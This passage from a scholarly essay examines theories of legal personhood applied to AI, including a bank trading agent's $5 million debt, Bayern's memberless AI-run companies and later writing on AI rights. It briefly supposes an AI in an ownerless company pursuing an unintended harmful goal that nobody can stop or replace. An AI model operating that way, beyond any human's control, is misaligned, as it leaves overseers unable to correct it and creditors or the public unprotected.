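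The scale of separateness relies on Kurki's idea of a legal platform, a named set of legal positions kept separate from others. If Mary founds a company, Mary Inc., she controls two platforms. She could lose her house because of a contract she signed for herself, but not normally because of Mary Inc.'s debts.

Separateness and independence need different scales. In many countries, for example, a teenager's savings are completely separate from her father's money, and his creditors can't take them. Yet he can have a say in how she spends them, so she ranks high for separateness but not for independence. An AI system could have the opposite combination if a bank let it trade without supervision but kept all the money in the bank's own name.

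### Who pays a $5 million debt

Suppose that a bank's AI trading agent makes a series of bad deals and owes other traders $5 million. Suppose also that the bank has not committed fraud or guaranteed anyone else's debts. The table shows who would pay under three arrangements, and whether the AI would be a legal person under each theory.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Orthodox View | Bundle Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
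| The agent is the bank's tool | The bank pays $5 million | Not a person | Not a person |
| The agent runs a subsidiary that holds $1 million and that the bank can close | The subsidiary pays $1 million, and the other traders lose $4 million | A person | Not a person |
| The agent controls a company that has no members and holds $1 million | The company pays $1 million, and the other traders lose $4 million | A person | A person |

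If the law treats the agent as a tool, the trades are the bank's own. The bank owes the full amount, though it may be able to sue the agent's designer. The agent has no money, rights or duties of its own, so it is not a person under either theory. If the law instead treated the agent as the bank's representative, the bank might owe less, because a representative that exceeds its authority doesn't always bind the person it acts for.

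With the subsidiary, the bank loses the $1 million it put in, but the other traders can't claim the rest from the bank. The protection is one-way, because the bank's creditors could get at the subsidiary's money if the bank went bankrupt.

Kurki compares this arrangement to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage. A slave with a *peculium* could run a business and make contracts. The master owned whatever the slave acquired and was liable to the slave's creditors, but only up to the value of the fund. If a slave with a fund worth 1,000 coins ran up debts of 5,000, the creditors could recover 1,000 from the master. The master could also take the fund back at any time. Michalczak also mentions the *peculium* in a note to his chapter.

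Kurki argues that the Orthodox View would make the AI running the subsidiary a legal person. The AI can decide whether to sue a debtor or waive the debt, which counts as holding a right under the will theory, and it has duties separate from the bank's. It is not a person under the Bundle Theory, because one of the incidents of personhood is not being owned by someone else. The bank owns the whole arrangement and can end it at any time, so the AI is an extension of the bank, as the slave's business was an extension of the master's.

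A defender of the Orthodox View could reply that the subsidiary is the legal person that holds the rights and duties, and the AI is only its manager. Similarly, a human director who decides whether to sue for a company's money doesn't own the claim. Most company lawyers would say the same. Kurki can't accept this reply, because he denies that a company with a single owner is a legal person. He thinks it only gives its owner a second platform. A company with many members is different, since it carries out a project that they share and no member can normally close it alone. His theory gives a sensible answer about the AI, but only by departing from the ordinary legal view of companies.

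The company with no members comes from the American law professor Shawn Bayern, who described it in 2015. Someone founds a limited liability company with an agreement that it will do whatever a particular AI system decides, and then withdraws. Under a model law for American states, a limited liability company can exist for up to ninety days without members, for example after its only member dies. Bayern argues that the founding agreement can waive this limit, so the company can continue indefinitely. In another version, two companies run by AI each become a member of the other before the founder leaves both. Neither version requires an advanced AI system, since a few simple rules for buying and selling shares would be enough.

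Kurki treats this as a thought experiment, without vouching for Bayern's reading of American law. He agrees with the Orthodox View that the AI would be a legal person if the scheme works, because nobody would own the company or be able to take back control of it. He says a slave who gained irrevocable control of a company would be a legal person too, though an unusual one, who would have a name like "Mary Inc." and could not marry.

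This raises a problem for his theory, because he normally holds that only beings with ultimate value can have claim-rights, and the trading agent has no ultimate value. He answers that an AI can have interests as the administrator of a project that humans have set up. He imagines an AI running a foundation that preserves an old manuscript. The AI doesn't care about the manuscript, but as administrator it has an interest in people paying what they owe the foundation. If the foundation replaces the AI after five years, its claim-rights pass to the new one.

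The example suggests that the rights belong to the foundation rather than to whichever AI is running it. If so, the memberless company in the trading case would be a legal person, but the AI would not. The distinction also matters for the new American laws such as Idaho's, which denies personhood to artificial intelligence but doesn't obviously prevent an AI from controlling a company that is already a legal person.

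Kurki then supposes that a programming error makes the AI pursue something harmful that nobody wanted. As long as the law kept enforcing the AI's contracts, he would still call it a legal person, since no one else is left to hold the rights. But he thinks it would probably be a moral mistake for a legal system to allow this.

The other traders would recover $1 million from either company, so they should care about how much money it holds, not whether the AI running it is a person. A legislature could protect them by requiring such companies to hold more money or buy insurance. The main difference is that the bank can then replace the agent running its subsidiary or close the business, while the company without members has no owner who could do either.

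### What Pietrzykowski's category offers AI

Pietrzykowski's non-personal subjects of law must be sentient, so the category excludes a trading agent that feels nothing, however much money it controls. Any reason to make it a legal person would be the practical one he gives for companies.

In his Polish book *Ludzkie niezbyt ludzkie*, Pietrzykowski lists research on artificial intelligence, along with biology and neuroscience, among the developments undermining the law's present understanding of persons. In *Personhood Beyond Humanism* (2018), whose subtitle mentions "autonomous agents" alongside animals and chimeras, he again proposes non-personal subjecthood as an alternative to making animals persons. He doesn't restrict the category to animals, so a sentient machine could in principle belong to it.

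Pietrzykowski's rule would protect such a machine differently from Kurki's imagined Robot Welfare Act, which bans particular acts of cruelty and leaves everything else to the owner. Under Pietrzykowski's rule, a company that wanted to delete a sentient system would have to consider whether deletion was bad for the system and whether the company's reasons were good enough. A court might still allow the deletion if the system was very expensive to run, just as it might allow an experiment on rabbits to develop an important vaccine.

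It would be hard to find out which machines qualify. With animals, Pietrzykowski can look for nervous systems and behaviour like those of humans. A computer has no nervous system, and a program trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

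## The book's reception and its influence on writing about AI rights

### Two reviews in 2018

The book's first reviewers judged it in light of their own research. One reviewer, Zibner, was a doctoral student in Brno, Czech Republic, studying whether an AI system could be the author of a copyrighted work. He called the theory in the first part of the book "brilliantly done", though he wanted a closer link to practice. He thought the second part, with the chapters by Pietrzykowski, Kurki and Michalczak, should have been the most valuable, but he found it "quite vague and half-empty", especially on AI.

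Michalczak's arguments were well structured, but Zibner thought ethical problems alone were not enough. He wanted to know what kinds of personhood an AI system could have, and with what limits. He also noticed that the bioethics chapters take their examples only from humans and animals, and that the book has no conclusion to tie its ten chapters together.

Wookey, who had studied animal law, was much more enthusiastic. In an animal law journal, he welcomed the book as "fundamental groundwork" for a concept of personhood that would protect animals better. He mainly discussed the chapters that bear on animals, and counted Michalczak's among them. He liked that the authors expose weaknesses in present thinking without offering final answers, while Zibner had complained that their conclusions were too broad.

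Zibner's 2018 review was right about AI, and Kurki supplied much of what Zibner had asked for in *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), which has a chapter on AI. Later writers on AI could draw on both books, but the second covers the subject far more extensively.

### Writers on AI who cite the 2017 book

In *Rights for Robots* (2021), the American political scientist Gellers asks under what conditions some robots might have moral or legal rights, and draws on the law on animals and nature. His chapter on personhood cites the editors' introduction to the 2017 book and the chapters by Kurki and Pietrzykowski.

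Gellers takes from Kurki a distinction between two reasons why something might be unable to have rights. A rock is not the kind of thing that can have them, while a slave is the right kind of thing but was denied the status by law. Anyone who says that robots can't have rights should therefore explain which reason they mean. Gellers also reports Kurki's suggestion that legal personhood is a "cluster concept" without a sharp boundary, which became the Bundle Theory. He says that some of the ideas he surveys there inspired his own framework. He takes from Pietrzykowski the point that personhood for AI might be justified if it helped people settle who is liable for what a machine does.

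Unlike both, Gellers gives most weight to relations. People in Japan have held funerals for hundreds of broken Aibo robot dogs, and courts have treated ships as persons because this helped to settle disputes between human beings. He argues that relations of this sort underlie every kind of personhood, and that even tests of reason or consciousness rely on traits in which people recognise themselves. His argument does more to explain why people might want to protect a companion robot than to show that they should, since people can love a robot that feels nothing and be indifferent to a laboratory rat that suffers.

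The Polish legal scholar Wojtczak cites both the 2017 book and Kurki's 2019 book in *Endowing Artificial Intelligence with legal subjectivity* (2021). She mentions the 2017 book only as an example of work that compares AI with animals or companies. She thinks such comparisons assume a ranking with humans at the top, followed by companies, present-day AI and animals. In this ranking, the more sentience and reason something has by human standards, the higher its place and the more legal status it gets.

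She rejects the ladder because nobody can observe another being's sentience or reason directly, and because the law already recognises people who have little of either. Her test is presence in social life. A man in a coma doesn't take part in conversations, but he is still someone's brother, and his wife is still someone's sister-in-law. Anything present in this way can be a legal subject if people value it for its own sake or for its usefulness. By this test, a self-driving car is only a means of transport, however autonomous it is. A closely supervised chatbot might qualify, because it can persuade someone to sign a contract.

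Wojtczak accepts the "general spirit" of the Bundle Theory but not all its details. The theory allows lawmakers to give an AI system only the rights and duties that are useful and safe. She would let the law recognise an AI as the author of what it creates, with narrow rights, and suggests compulsory insurance as one way to cover any damage it causes. Księżak and Wojtczak (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Subjectivity*, similarly propose a status that is "punctual, contextual, and limited" to areas where the AI's social role justifies it.

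Her test avoids having to find out which machines feel anything, but it has an unwelcome result for human beings. She notes that societies which accepted the killing of newborns did not count the dead children as heirs or even as relatives. This may describe those societies accurately, but using it as a reason to grant or refuse rights would let a society exclude people by ignoring them.

Neither Wojtczak's article nor Gellers's chapter on personhood cites Michalczak by name. The book influenced both writers through its general theory and its discussion of animals, but hardly at all through Michalczak's chapter on software agents.

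### A bundle for every machine

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose treating personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and responsibilities, so that societies can give different AI systems different bundles. They write that their position resembles the one in Kurki's 2019 book, but that they emphasize more how much the bundle can vary.

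Leibo and colleagues also modeled their theory on the work of Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed in 1992 that communities can divide up property rights, so that someone may use a piece of land without being allowed to sell it. Leibo and colleagues wanted to divide up personhood in the same way. Kurki also compares personhood with ownership, which partly explains why the two theories are similar.

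Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns the money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could seize the AI's money or "arrest" its software. The AI would need a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, but nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious.

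Kurki argues that some things, such as a sip of coffee, cannot be legal persons, but Leibo and colleagues recognise no such limit. In their view, communities confer every kind of personhood, including human personhood, and should ask which obligations it would be useful to assign. This is a convenient way to think about an ownerless program. But if human personhood also depends on collective recognition, it is hard to explain why a society was wrong to refuse to recognise its slaves as persons.

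The comparison with ships is also weaker than it looks because, as Alexander and colleagues point out, arresting a ship doesn't make it a person. The procedure gives a court power over property when the owner is absent or unknown, and the judgment binds everyone with an interest in that property. A court might therefore be able to seize an ownerless AI's money without recognising the AI as a person. Seizing the software would be less useful, because someone could have copied it first.

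### Fictional persons and legal identity

Alexander and colleagues cite Kurki's 2019 chapter on AI, partly as an example of writing that leaves questions open or conflates legal distinctions. They care most about the distinction between fictional and non-fictional legal persons. The law creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them. Non-fictional persons, such as human beings, already exist, and the law only recognises this by giving them a legal identity, usually through registration at birth. This identity carries rights that a state may not take away, such as freedom from slavery.

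Alexander and colleagues judge each option by how coherent it would leave the law, and so they would keep treating present AI systems as objects. Future systems may be harder to fit in, because people may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which they can't do if it is an object. Creating a fictional person for each robot would solve some of these problems, but they doubt that this solution would last. For a small class of very humanlike systems, they tentatively prefer legal identity.

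Alexander and colleagues reject anything in between, and they draw the opposite lesson from slavery to Kurki's. Kurki uses the example of slaves to show that someone can have part of legal personhood. Alexander and colleagues agree that slaves were a hybrid, but argue that this hybrid status made the law deeply incoherent and contributed to a war. Kurki could accept this, because he describes partial personhood without recommending it. The example also proves less than they claim, because the worst thing about slavery was what it did to the slaves, and a law that consistently treated them as objects would have been no better.

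Their own standard has a similar weakness. They say that the rights of non-fictional persons depend on what those beings deserve, but they argue for recognising some AI systems without assuming that the systems can feel anything. If a machine otherwise deserves nothing, making family law tidier is not a reason to think it deserves a right to life.

### Companies run by AI

In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a company structure based on the bundle idea. Brensing cites Kurki's 2019 book and Leibo and colleagues for the view that lawmakers can tailor legal personhood to a purpose. Each AI system would act through an operating company with a fixed purpose, and people would control a holding company above it. Brensing is preparing a trial with limited companies in the European Union.

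Brensing's argument is precautionary. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will be conscious, and it may do serious harm that no human chose, so Brensing thinks governments should build suitable institutions before they have the answers. The holding company is partly a response to the American law professor Lynn LoPucki, who warned in 2017 that companies controlled by algorithms, like those Bayern had described, would help people evade responsibility. Under Brensing's plan, humans would remain ultimately liable.

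But on Kurki's theory the AI in this plan would probably not be a legal person, because human beings could take back control, as the bank could with its subsidiary in the trading example. Brensing uses Kurki's idea that personhood consists of separable parts, but would call the AI a person where Kurki would regard it as an extension of its human owners. If the holding company must pay whatever the operating company can't, an injured person gains little from the AI's separate status.

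Claudio Novelli also defends limited personhood for practical reasons. According to Brensing's summary of Novelli's 2023 article, limited personhood could help distribute liability when many people have built, supplied and used an AI system, and civil law could accommodate it without revising its doctrines. Like Brensing's proposal, this is a bundle of rights and duties designed for a specific purpose. Novelli gives a reason for creating such a bundle, while Kurki mostly explains what one would be.

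*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) is more sceptical about the need for new legal persons. It accepts that a state could give AI some kind of legal personality, and cites Kurki there, but the cited pages, 127 to 152, can't be from his chapter in the 2017 book, which ends on page 89. It notes that churches, governments and international bodies are all groups of human beings, although a few truly non-human things have also become legal persons. It also mentions the philosopher John Dewey's remark, a century ago, that theories of personality had sometimes made it harder for courts to decide particular questions.

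A proposal for limited AI personhood may not have been influenced by Kurki, because the idea was in print before the 2017 book. Gellers describes a 2010 article by Bert-Jaap Koops, Mireille Hildebrandt and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle that set out three stages for the law. Courts would first stretch existing rules, then the law would give machines limited personhood with strict liability, and in the long term it might give them full personhood. The middle stage has much in common with what Wojtczak and Brensing propose.

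### Fasel's simpler definition

The main objection to Kurki appeared in a symposium on his 2019 book in the journal *Revus*. In *Shaving Ockham*, Fasel argues that a legal person is simply a holder of fundamental rights. These rights protect basic interests such as life and liberty, other interests can't easily override them, and the holder or a representative can enforce them in court. The title refers to Ockham's razor, the principle that a simpler explanation is better if it explains as much.

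Under Fasel's definition, a baby is a legal person because she has human rights, but a dog protected by an anti-cruelty law is not, because that protection is too weak to be a fundamental right. Most foetuses are not legal persons for the same reason, though Fasel notes that the constitutions of Slovakia and Chile give foetuses some fundamental rights. Slaves were not legal persons under this definition, because they had no human rights. Companies are legal persons because many countries give them some fundamental rights, such as the right to property.

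Fasel also thinks Kurki misread the lawyers he argued against. Steven Wise, who led the campaign to free Tommy, and the legal scholar Gary Francione both accepted that cruelty laws could give animals rights in a thin sense, but they were asking for something stronger. If so, the Orthodox View was never quite what the animal-rights movement believed, and refuting it does less to change the debate. The claim that the division between persons and things is too simple was not new either, since Francione had noted in 1995 that the law treated slaves as both persons and property.

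The definition is simpler than a list of incidents, and it works well for animals. It works less well for slaves because it ignores their criminal responsibility, though Fasel says in a note that he is leaving duties aside. It also has trouble with companies. Kurki writes in his 2023 book, as a broad generalisation, that fundamental-rights law in Europe typically doesn't cover companies, yet nobody concludes from this that European companies are not legal persons.

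Fasel also suggests that "legal person" may mean different things in different areas of law. In 2020 Switzerland's highest court considered whether citizens could propose giving fundamental rights to primates. The Swiss Civil Code defines persons as holders of rights and duties, but the court found that this definition doesn't apply to every area of law. Kurki instead wants a single theory, because he thinks the incidents of personhood work together.

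Others in the symposium questioned Kurki's starting points. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, objects that he never explains what the law needs the concept of legal personhood for. Aalto-Heinilä and Karhu (2021), in *Animals, slaves, and beyond*, examine the role of values in the shared judgements about who is a person, against which Kurki tests every definition.

### Persons and subjects

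Kurki mentions Fasel's proposal in one sentence of his 2023 book, as a new version of the Orthodox View that keeps its simplicity. He doesn't argue against it there. He concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain than his own theory and that it draws a clearer line between persons and everything else. His position on animals is close to Fasel's, because he accepts that they now have only "simple" rights, not "fundamental" ones, a distinction he takes from the legal scholar Saskia Stucki.

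As a partial compromise, Kurki distinguishes legal persons from legal subjects, an idea inspired by Pietrzykowski. He argues that the Orthodox View is roughly correct about subjects, while the Bundle Theory explains persons. The distinction also helps with translation, because lawyers in continental Europe often call a legal person a "subject of rights", which makes it sound contradictory to say that a dog has rights but is not a person.

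Kurki also allows something to be a subject of one area of law and not another. An infant and an adult are both subjects of contract law, though the infant is only a passive one. A dog is not a subject of contract law, but it can be a subject of animal-welfare law. This moves Kurki closer to Fasel's second suggestion, but he varies the meaning of "subject" and keeps one meaning for "person".

Kurki had already drawn the distinction in the 2019 book, and Fasel responded to it in 2021. Continental lawyers mostly treat the two terms as synonyms, so Kurki is asking them to change a long-standing habit. Fasel also doubts that the change would achieve much. If Tommy had won his case, he would have had the same right whether the court called him a person for the purposes of habeas corpus or, as Kurki would have preferred, a subject of habeas corpus.

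The distinction is more useful for AI. Brensing describes a 2025 proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues to give AI agents a legal duty to refuse unlawful instructions. If having any right or duty makes something a legal person, this duty alone would make the agent one. On Kurki's account, the agent would be a legal subject that its company could still own and switch off. It would not be a person under Fasel's definition either, because it would have no fundamental rights.

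The two theories could have different implications for the trading agent that controls a company without members. Kurki counts the agent as a legal person if the scheme works. Under Fasel's definition, the agent's status would depend on whether it had a fundamental right to the money or only ordinary ownership of it.
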